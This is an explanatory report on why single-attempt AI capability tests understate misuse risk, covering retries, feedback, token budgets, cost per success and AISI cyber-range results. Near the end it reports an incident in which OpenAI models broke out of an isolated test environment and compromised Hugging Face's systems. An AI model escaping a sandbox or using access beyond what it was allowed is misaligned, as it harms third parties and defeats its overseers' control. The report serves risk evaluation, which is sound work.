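A flaw may not be usable, so using it is a separate step with its own verifier. This check is even stronger, because the actor can run the attack on a copy of the target and see whether it works. Carlini and colleagues were very confident that the model's attacks were correct because they had run them, but they were less sure that they understood why the attacks worked. In another case, reading the code suggested that existing defences would make a flaw unusable, and only a trial showed that they did not.

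A reliable way to check results can replace some of the expertise an actor would otherwise need. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked an AI model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. They could tell that the attack worked without judging the model's reasoning.

### Failures that teach

An actor can learn from a failure what to change, as well as that they need to try again. In the earlier example, one plan in ten is right and always works. If there are only ten plans, an actor who picks one at random each time has a 65% chance of success within ten attempts. An actor who crosses off each failed plan is certain to succeed within ten, and needs 5.5 attempts on average instead of 10.

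Crossing off plans can also backfire, because a single failure is good evidence against a plan only if the right plan is reliable. If the right plan works only half the time, an actor who discards every plan after one failure may discard the right one, and so has a 50% chance of ever succeeding. If the actor instead keeps picking at random, their chance of having succeeded passes 50% at the fourteenth attempt and keeps rising.

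Wei and colleagues tested how much an AI agent for cyber exercises could improve by such means without outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model that was already behind the leading systems, on exercises from a security competition for high-school students. Each exercise requires the agent to find a hidden piece of text, so success can be checked without error. They removed ten exercises that could not be solved, set aside 54 for practice and tested the agent on the other 36. In a single attempt of up to 20 turns, the agent solved 58% of the test exercises.

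They then compared five ways to do better:

- **More attempts.** This is plain repetition from a fresh start.
- **Longer attempts.** The agent can take more turns before it has to stop.
- **Revised instructions.** The model rewrites the description of the task after each failure.
- **Self-training.** The model learns from records of its own successes on the practice exercises.
- **A revised workflow.** The model proposes new procedures for the agent to follow and keeps those that score best on the practice exercises.

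The agent's performance rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, with a budget of eight hours on one high-end processor, which cost less than $36. A 40% rise from the baseline of 58% gives about 81%. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's improvement, because the baseline is for one attempt, whereas Wei and colleagues scored the improvements in resettable settings by pass@k. Part of the gain is therefore what any agent would get from more attempts.

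Revising the instructions brought the largest gain and beat plain repetition at the same number of attempts. It needs only one extra call to the model after each failure. Pass@k from independent attempts therefore understates what an actor can do by letting the model learn from its mistakes. Each attempt now depends on the ones before it, so an evaluator can't estimate the effect with the formula of Chen and colleagues and has to run the whole sequence to see whether any attempt succeeds.

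Longer attempts helped too, but with diminishing returns, partly because the agent often got stuck repeating a command. Very long attempts could also exceed the amount of text the model can take in. Starting over fixes both problems but loses anything useful the agent had discovered.

After five passes of self-training on just 33 successful records, the model did better on the test exercises at every number of attempts. Ten passes gave a higher single-attempt score on the practice exercises but a lower score when the agent had many attempts, because its answers had become less varied and so extra attempts helped less.

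Self-training and a revised workflow both happen before the agent attempts its target, so an actor who will get only one attempt can still use them. They also take more resources, because the actor has to build a set of practice exercises and run the agent on them repeatedly. On a small budget, Wei and colleagues found that most of the added risk came from retrying and revising, which require a target that can be reset.

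Each of the 36 test exercises counts for almost three percentage points, and the results come from one model and one kind of competition. They show that improvement is possible with few resources, but the 40% figure is weak evidence about a newer model or a defended network.

### Correctness feedback and fresh starts

More recent models also do better when they can answer again, even when nobody tells them they were wrong. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They used six models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2025 and March 2026. Within one attempt, a model could submit an answer, keep working and submit another, up to 999 times. The attempt ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

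In one condition, the model received only confirmation after each submission that its answer had been saved. In the other, it received feedback that showed whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, gave a partial score, but didn't explain what was wrong. McFadyen and colleagues left their cyber exercises out of this comparison because they had run those only with feedback.

The table shows the average gain across models, in percentage points, from first submission to best result. The last two columns compare one long attempt with ten short ones that have the same total token budget.

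| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |

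Feedback helped by far the most on Humanity's Last Exam, where it almost tripled the gain, and it also helped on SWE-Bench Pro. Its effect on eventual success was not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks.

The gains from retrying without feedback depend partly on knowing which submission was correct. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept their correct answers. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

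Feedback seems to have helped mainly by keeping the models trying new answers. Without it, a model may settle on a wrong answer because nothing indicates that it should try another. More than nine in ten attempts without feedback, on every benchmark except TerminalBench, ended because the model kept repeating an answer. Among attempts that eventually succeeded, those with feedback did not reliably need fewer submissions, and on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro they needed slightly more.

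The number of submissions the models needed to achieve 90% of their total gain also varied. They needed three or fewer on FrontierMath and HealthBench, and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, they needed five with feedback and 14 without.

When the budget was large enough, dividing it among ten fresh attempts worked better on average than spending it on one long attempt, on all five benchmarks. On HealthBench, the ten short attempts did better once the total budget reached about 23,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, they did so only at 23 to 30 million tokens, because a software task takes a lot of work before an attempt can succeed. Someone who splits a small budget among too many attempts may end each one before it can succeed.

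Newer models gained less from fresh starts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. In Wei and colleagues' tests, by contrast, an older agent wasted its extra turns repeating commands. As models get better at correcting themselves, one long attempt may fix more of the mistakes that used to require a restart.

The scores for ten short attempts apply only if someone can pick out the correct one. On the two benchmarks with the largest gains from fresh starts, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, a separate AI model had to grade the answers against the benchmark's own criteria. An actor with a new question of that kind would have no such grader. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where answers can already be checked, for example by running a program or testing a formal proof. The actor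 can count on more of the measured gain in those areas, but the gain was smaller there in these tests.

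## What do retries do for a task with many steps?

The number of attempts needed to complete a task with many steps depends heavily on how much progress the actor loses when a step fails. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success. An actor who has to start over after any failure needs 2,046 step attempts on average, while one who can retry just the failed step needs an average of 20.

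### Starting over or keeping progress

Each step takes an average of 1/*p* attempts to succeed, which is two here, so the ten steps take an average of 20 attempts.

For the other figure, let *A*ₙ be the mean number of attempts needed to get *n* steps right in a row. The actor first has to get *n* − 1 steps right in a row, which takes *A*ₙ₋₁ attempts on average, and then makes one more attempt. Half the time that attempt fails, and the actor needs another *A*ₙ attempts from the beginning. So:

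*A*ₙ = *A*ₙ₋₁ + 1 + ½*A*ₙ, which gives *A*ₙ = 2(*A*ₙ₋₁ + 1)

If a failure sends the actor back to the start, one step takes 2 attempts, two steps take 6, three take 14, and ten take 2,046. Each extra step slightly more than doubles the total. An actor who keeps their progress needs only two more attempts for each extra step.

For any *p*, an actor who has to start over needs (1 − *p*¹⁰)/(*p*¹⁰(1 − *p*)) attempts on average to complete ten steps.

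| Success rate at every step | Mean step attempts if any failure means starting over | Mean step attempts if progress is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19 | 11 |
| 50% | 2,046 | 20 |
| 10% | 11 billion | 100 |

Keeping progress makes an otherwise impossible task feasible for an actor who is bad at every step, but it saves little for one who is good at all of them.

If only one step is unreliable, its position matters to an actor who has to start over after each failure. Suppose nine steps always work and the other has a *p* of 1%. An actor who keeps their progress needs 109 attempts on average, wherever the weak step is. An actor who starts over also needs 109 if the weak step comes first, because a failure there wastes no earlier work. If it comes last, each failure wastes nine successful steps, and the average rises to 1,000.

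### When an actor can retry one step at a time

An actor can retry one step without repeating the earlier ones only if the failure shows at that step, they can save their progress, and their materials or access survive the failure. Computer work often meets these conditions. A program that crashes usually does so at once, the programmer still has the earlier version, and the crash uses nothing up. In a workshop, a failed step may ruin the part made in the previous steps, so the worker has to make it again.

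Hidden errors add many step attempts even when the actor can save all progress. If errors in the ten steps show only in a final test, the actor has to carry out all ten steps on every run. Only 1 run in 1,024 succeeds, so the mean is 10,240 step attempts. This is five times the figure for starting over after visible failures, because no run ends early.

Now suppose the actor can see and retry failures at nine of the steps, but an error at the first step shows only in the final test. The nine steps take 18 attempts on average. The first takes one, because the actor has no reason to repeat it. A run averages 19 attempts, and half of the runs fail the final test, so the actor needs 38 attempts on average to succeed. This assumes that an early error doesn't affect the later steps and that the actor starts over after failing the test.

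| Steps whose errors show only at the end | Mean step attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 38 |
| 2 | 72 |
| 5 | 480 |
| 10 | 10,240 |

An intermediate test can therefore greatly reduce the number of attempts. If all ten errors are hidden but the actor can test and save their work after the fifth step, each half takes 160 attempts on average, and the total falls from 10,240 to 320.

### The limit set by a one-shot step

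A one-shot step is one that the actor can try only once in a campaign. For example, an intruder might have a single chance to act before a defender shuts them out. If that step has a 20% chance of success, the whole campaign has at most a 20% chance, because every step must succeed.

Suppose one step can be tried only once and has a 20% chance of success, and the actor has a 50% chance of getting through the other steps. The campaign then has a 10% chance of success. Retrying the other steps can raise that chance towards 20%, but no further. If two independent steps can each be tried only once, with 20% and 50% chances of success, the campaign's chance cannot exceed 10%.

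The actor can raise the limit by improving their odds at the one-shot step, for instance by practising on a copy of the target. The only other way is to find more targets. If five similar targets are available and a failure at one doesn't affect the others, the actor gets five tries at the step, and the chance of at least one success is 67%.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a task called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. McFadyen and colleagues describe the aim as stealing data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model begins with access to the network, which has no active defenders.

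Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, although The Decoder had earlier reported AISI's figure as 2 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be chance. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

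By the summer, less capable models could sometimes finish too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 finished 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. The best models finished 6 or 7 of 10. Kimi K3's developer had announced it would release the model for anyone to download.

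AISI then built harder simulations. In December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault cut short one other run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded.

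A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, which qualifies these results. Even so, retries would add little for the two Astra models on this simulation. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate there is probably above 78%.

### What a 30% completion rate implies

Restarts would matter for Mythos Preview, which completed the task in 3 of 10 runs. If its true completion rate is 30%, the chance of at least one completion in ten fresh runs is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. But a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so that chance could be anywhere between 50% and almost 100%.

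If the 32 steps are independent and equally hard, and any failure ends the run, the 30% success rate also implies that each step succeeds about 96% of the time (the 32nd root of 0.3).

The average number of steps completed does not fit those assumptions well. With a 96% success rate at every step, failed runs would have completed about 12 steps on average. The ten runs averaged 22 steps and three completed all 32, so the seven that failed averaged about 18. The later steps may have been harder, or runs may have used up their token budget before finishing. AISI found that the model was still making progress when it reached that limit.

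An agent can retry a step within the same run, so the assumption that any failure ends the run is also wrong. The 96% is then the chance of eventually getting past a step, and *p* could be much lower. Suppose an agent has a *p* of 50% and gets up to five attempts at each step. It gets past each step 97% of the time and completes all 32 steps in 36% of runs. With only one attempt per step, it would complete about one run in four billion. An agent that fails half of its attempts can therefore have a completion rate near 30%, if a failed attempt doesn't end the run.

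Restarts may not help an agent that always stops at the same place. On average, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that progress records do not show whether such a stall happens because one step is too hard or because the model cannot sustain a long plan.

If a run stalls because one step is too hard, a restart will meet the same obstacle, and the actor needs help with that step. If it stalls because the agent has lost track of a long plan, a new agent that continues from the saved progress may succeed. An evaluator could investigate which cause applies by starting several new runs from where the first one stalled.

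### A constant risk of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple rule for how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. He used data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which the research organisation METR gave AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and compared their success with how long the tasks take people.

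Ord found that a constant hazard rate fits the results roughly as well as METR's own curve. This means that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in the time a human would take. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the task length squares the success rate, so an agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

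METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks. Ord's rule implies an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate for that success rate was 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

One explanation is that a longer task has more steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attempt. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, dividing up a task would help a lot. An agent with a half-life of one hour would on average need 16 runs to complete a four-hour task, but only eight one-hour attempts if someone could check and save its work after every hour.

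People did not fit the rule. They succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. Under the rule, their success rate at 12 hours would have been 6%, but it was above 20%. They may have been better at correcting mistakes. Ord also pointed out that combining results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

In February 2026, Ord revised his view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably falls over the course of a task, after Hamilton found that success rates drop more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk implies.

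But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that mixing easy and hard tasks can also produce that pattern. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, it succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, the 50% rate at one hour would imply 25% at two hours. The agent does better than that even though its risk stays constant within each task.

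Zhao shows that running each task twice can help separate the explanations. In the example, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time, exactly as often as a single run of a two-hour task. This match occurs when the risk is constant within each task, even if some tasks are harder than others. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than the single two-hour run, the risk is rising within tasks.

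When Zhao applied this test to METR's records, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. For the five strongest models in the first data release, the test suggested a rising risk. In the second release, this result disappeared for the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, which the data cannot confirm. An apparent rise may mean only that tasks which take people longer are disproportionately hard for AI agents.

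None of these analyses predicts success at a particular hazardous task. METR's tasks had automatic scoring, generous resources and no other agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that newer models adapted to their mistakes more often, but still struggled where they got no clear feedback. A hazardous task can depend on one step that takes an expert a few minutes but that the actor almost always fails, and you can't tell from the task's length whether it has such a step.

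### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used error correction at each step to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20-disk solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one move in 100 wrong would, on average, make its first error after about 100 moves.

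The system gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the strategy for solving the puzzle and the current position of the disks. It collected answers for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or wrongly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong. It completed the puzzle without an error.

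If *p* is the chance that an answer is right and all wrong answers are the same, the right one wins by a lead of *d* votes with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ)

If *p* is 99.9% and the lead is three, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of making any error is about 0.1%. Without voting, the same model would make about a thousand errors.

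Dividing the task into single moves kept the cost down. Whole sequences of moves rarely match from one answer to the next, so voting on them takes far longer to produce a winner. According to Meyerson and colleagues' formula, giving each copy 1,000 moves instead of one would make the task more than 10,000 times as expensive for a model with a 1% error rate.

Voting needs no verifier, which would make it useful to an actor who cannot check each step, but it requires the right answer to be more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer gets three votes ahead first only 23% of the time, so voting is worse than a single attempt. With a verifier, the same model would find the right answer in 2.5 attempts on average.

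The errors also have to be mostly independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both, but one move in the full puzzle still needed 18 rounds of voting.

The experiment supports the claim that a model can carry out a very long plan if it is already reliable at each step. It doesn't show that a model can find the plan, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined the steps. They also chose a puzzle in which the position is always known exactly and a wrong proposal does no harm until someone acts on it. An actor could use voting in the same way for the calculations in a hazardous task, but agreeing on the right action doesn't make it more likely to succeed if it fails 99% of the time when the actor carries it out.

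## How can a single-attempt test understate misuse risk?

A test that gives a model one attempt at each task measures how often the model succeeds, but not how hard it would be for someone to keep trying until it does. The test may also record a zero for a task that the model would solve occasionally, or stop an attempt that would have succeeded with more time. In each case, the score makes misuse look harder than it is. Scores that count many attempts can overstate the risk, because they include retries that a real actor may be unable to make.

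### The price of one success

The expected cost per success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so a rare success can still be cheap if each attempt costs little. Irregular, which proposed the measure for AI evaluations, gives figures for the encryption exercise with the 1.7% success rate and for one in which the same model had to move through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

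| Exercise | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success | Budget for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 | about $670 |
| Network movement and known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 | about $2,850 |

Judged by success rate, the encryption exercise is the harder of the two, yet a success there costs less than a quarter as much.

A budget equal to the expected cost gives only about a 63% chance of success, and a 95% chance takes about three times as much. The chance of *k* failures in a row, (1 − *p*)ᵏ, is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ when *p* is small, which falls to 5% when *k* times *p* is about 3. For the encryption exercise, where *p* is 1.7%, that means 175 runs, or about $670. The actor would rarely spend it all, and would spend about $213 on average, because they stop at the first success.

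Whether such a price deters anyone depends on the actor. Irregular considers $100 or even $1,000 affordable for groups that attack many systems and accept frequent failure. The price of an attempt matters as much as the success rate. At a 5% success rate, a success costs $2 on average if each attempt costs 10 cents, and $2,000 if each costs $100. Irregular notes that a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so it suggests that evaluators repeat their tests regularly or report token counts alongside dollar costs.

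The estimates can be very rough when successes are rare. Irregular doesn't state how many runs it made, but one success in 24 runs would give the 4.16% rate. If that was the result, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be from $190 to $38,000.

The cost per attempt also varies between actors. Irregular notes that an actor who has already invested in good tools may pay less than the evaluator did, and one who cannot reproduce the evaluator's software may pay more. Irregular recommends a safety margin to account for this difference.

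### What a score of zero rules out

If a model fails every run, nobody can calculate an expected cost per success, because there are no successes to divide by. An evaluator can still calculate the highest success rate that fits the result. The usual convention is to find the *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05¹ᐟⁿ

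Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% upper bound. For more than about 20 runs, it is close to 3/*n*.

| Runs without a success | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that fails all ten attempts may therefore have a true success rate of 25%. Even after 100 failures, the true rate could be 3%, which would give an actor a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts. The bound is the worst plausible case, and the true rate may well be zero. But an evaluator who sees no successes cannot rule out, at this level of confidence, that an actor making the same number of attempts would probably succeed.

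Combining results from many tasks doesn't rule out a substantial success rate on one of them. Suppose a model fails ten runs on each of 40 tasks. After 400 failures, the average success rate is probably below 0.75%. But if one task had a *p* of 26% and the other 39 had a *p* of zero, the average would be 0.65%, still within that bound. An actor who needs only that one task could expect to complete it in about four attempts.

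The bound is also a reason for evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up. If *p* is at most 3/*n*, the expected cost per success is at least *n*/3 times the cost of one run, or a third of everything the evaluator spent. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that the evaluator abandons after $2. A success probably costs at least $3,300 in the first case and at least 67 cents in the second. An evaluator could report both results as "0%", or even as "0 out of 100" if each run cost $100 in the first case and two cents in the second.

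Evaluators can use the same calculation to decide when to stop. Irregular suggests basing the limit on what the relevant actors can afford. If evaluators are concerned about a group that could spend $1,000 per success, they need to spend about $3,000 without a success before they can be 95% confident that a success costs more than the group could spend. Irregular wants the reported cost to include tools and human assistance as well as running the model.

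These bounds apply only to attempts like the ones in the test. If an actor gives the model better software or lets it work longer, *p* can exceed the bound.

### Attempts that end too soon

An attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure, so a low token limit can hide a capability completely. If a task takes at least 30 million tokens and the limit is 10 million, the model fails every time. Repeating attempts under the same limit doesn't help, so pass@1 and pass@k are both zero.

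AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, covers experiments in which AISI and Irregular raised their limits on the length of an attempt. Each tested leading models released by the end of November 2025 on a selection of its own private cyber exercises. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the record of earlier work so that the models could keep track of a long attempt.

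The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Across the range AISI tested, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Older models tended to stop improving early, so a low limit made little difference to their scores. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow.

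AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens per attempt and might reach 30% with 50 million. On average, an actor would need 20 attempts to succeed with the smaller budget, but only three or four with the larger one.

A single actor could still afford the long attempts. At AISI's limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged less than $1 for its easier exercises and up to $20 for most of the harder ones, although a few exercises averaged nearly $100 per run.

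An evaluator faces a much larger bill than an actor, because a test covers many tasks and often many models. At $10 a run, 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $100,000 per model. An actor with one target could make 100 attempts for $1,000. Even at less than $2 each, the 21,730 attempts run for HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents, cost about $40,000 in total, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The number of attempts in a test may therefore reflect the evaluator's budget more than anything about the actors of concern.

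For its March results, AISI made enough runs to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. It also couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from that of the software around them. It cites METR results suggesting that the improvement may not continue for every kind of software task.

### The budget at which a success is cheapest

A larger budget per attempt makes success more likely but failures more expensive. AISI and Irregular found that the expected cost per success on difficult exercises first fell and then rose as they increased the budget. When the budget is very small, the cost per success is high because so few attempts succeed. With a very large one, most of the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve.

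A made-up example shows the pattern. Suppose a million tokens cost 20 cents and every attempt uses its full budget.

| Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1 | 0.5% | $200 |
| 10 million | $2 | 4% | $50 |
| 50 million | $10 | 12% | $83 |
| 100 million | $20 | 13% | $154 |

An actor who can retry freely would do best with 10 million tokens per attempt. Someone with only one chance would choose 100 million, because they value the extra percentage point in their chance of success more than the money. A test at 5 million tokens would make the task look four times as expensive as it needs to be.

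AISI recommends that evaluators look for the token budget with the lowest expected cost per success, to avoid overestimating that cost or paying for unproductive tokens. This works well for estimating what a patient actor would spend. It is less suitable for finding the limit of what a model can do. In the example, an evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would report a success rate of 4% rather than 13%, and would miss any task that takes more tokens than that to solve.

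An actor might save money by stopping runs sooner. In Irregular's network exercise, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, compared with $40.18 for all runs, because a run ends when the model reaches its goal, while many failed runs continue to the limit. If every successful run had cost less than $10, stopping all runs at $10 would have cut the expected cost per success from $965 to about $240. Some successful runs may have cost more, which would make the saving smaller.

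### Why the budget changes a model's time horizon

Evaluators often summarise progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about 80% of tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

A later AISI report, *More compute, more capability*, found that the leading models' 80% time horizon on its cyber exercises rose from roughly two hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Older models generally gained less.

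This is probably because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. That number grew roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which makes it look as though the model can handle only short ones. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

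The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who kept to the smaller budget would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, which tests clinical reasoning, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI found the largest gains where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and suggests gains may be smaller where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable.

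Even with a generous budget, an 80% time horizon is a strict standard for an actor who can retry. Under Ord's rule of a constant risk of failure, a model still succeeds 5% of the time on tasks 13 times as long as its 80% horizon, so an actor would need 20 attempts on average to complete one. The rule is a rough description, and such long tasks would also need much larger token budgets. But an actor who can make 20 attempts can still take on tasks well beyond the 80% horizon.

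### When counting many attempts overstates the risk

Evaluators who report only pass@100 can overstate misuse risk. That score applies to an actor who can start over after each failure. If the first failure alerts a defender, the actor's chance of success may be closer to pass@1.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft guidance for developers of general-purpose AI models, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), notes that some actors can try a task many times, for instance when they test an attack on a copy of the target. Others need high accuracy on every attempt, for instance when they attack a closely monitored system, or when they search for flaws and a person has to examine everything the model reports.

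The need for human checking can also make retries much more expensive. If *c* is the cost of an attempt and *v* is the cost of checking its result, the expected cost per success is:

(*c* + *v*) / *p*

For the encryption exercise, checking is automatic and *v* is almost zero. If an expert had to spend an hour checking each result instead, at $100 an hour, the expected cost per success would rise from $224 to about $6,100, nearly all of it for the expert's time. The actor would also have to find an expert willing to help, and a pass@k score doesn't account for any of this.

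Repeated attempts can inflate scores on questions with few possible answers. A model that chooses at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right on one attempt, but a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten. On yes-or-no questions, five random attempts give a 97% chance. The model gets these scores only because the evaluator has an answer key, which a real actor would lack.

Evaluators can avoid this by using tasks whose answers are hard to guess, such as finding a long piece of hidden text. If they use multiple-choice questions, they need to compare pass@k with what guessing would achieve in the same number of attempts. With four options, random guessing would score about 94% after ten attempts, so a score of 95% is only about one percentage point above chance.

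### What capability scores leave out

Some researchers argue that a capability score wouldn't measure risk even if it counted attempts correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, note that a risk assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it would do. A capability test identifies a hazard and provides some of the information needed to estimate its frequency. It doesn't measure whether criminals would adopt the technology. Adoption depends on whether the technology saves them money, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill and gets past existing defences at least as well as their current methods.

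Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Language models can write convincing phishing emails cheaply, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. An industry group saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly. It attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the criminals. If so, a better score at writing them, on one attempt or a thousand, would be little help in predicting the number of attacks. They accept that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the technology.

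Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chat assistant. Three leading models of the time answered at least 90% of them, and 33% to 55% of the answers were correct. They nevertheless rated the risk as moderate, because the assistants sped up known techniques but did not enable complete beginners to carry out whole attacks.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the counterargument that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. A capability that attackers ignore today may become useful when prices or circumstances change, so broad testing gives early warning. They reply that researchers can't test everything and still have to set priorities. Both positions are compatible with reporting costs, and the paper calls for economic measures alongside capability scores.

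Their conclusion about chat assistants is now weak evidence about cyberattacks, because newer models can act without a person carrying out each step. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models carried out much of the operation themselves.

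The argument remains stronger for weapons that need physical materials. CSIS notes that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. An actor without them gains nothing from a hundred more explanations. CSIS therefore recommends that evaluators specify the actor, what that actor already has, which obstacle the model removes and which remain. A model that is unreliable at one step could be very useful to a state laboratory that has everything else, but useless to an individual who doesn't.

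### How many attempts evaluators report

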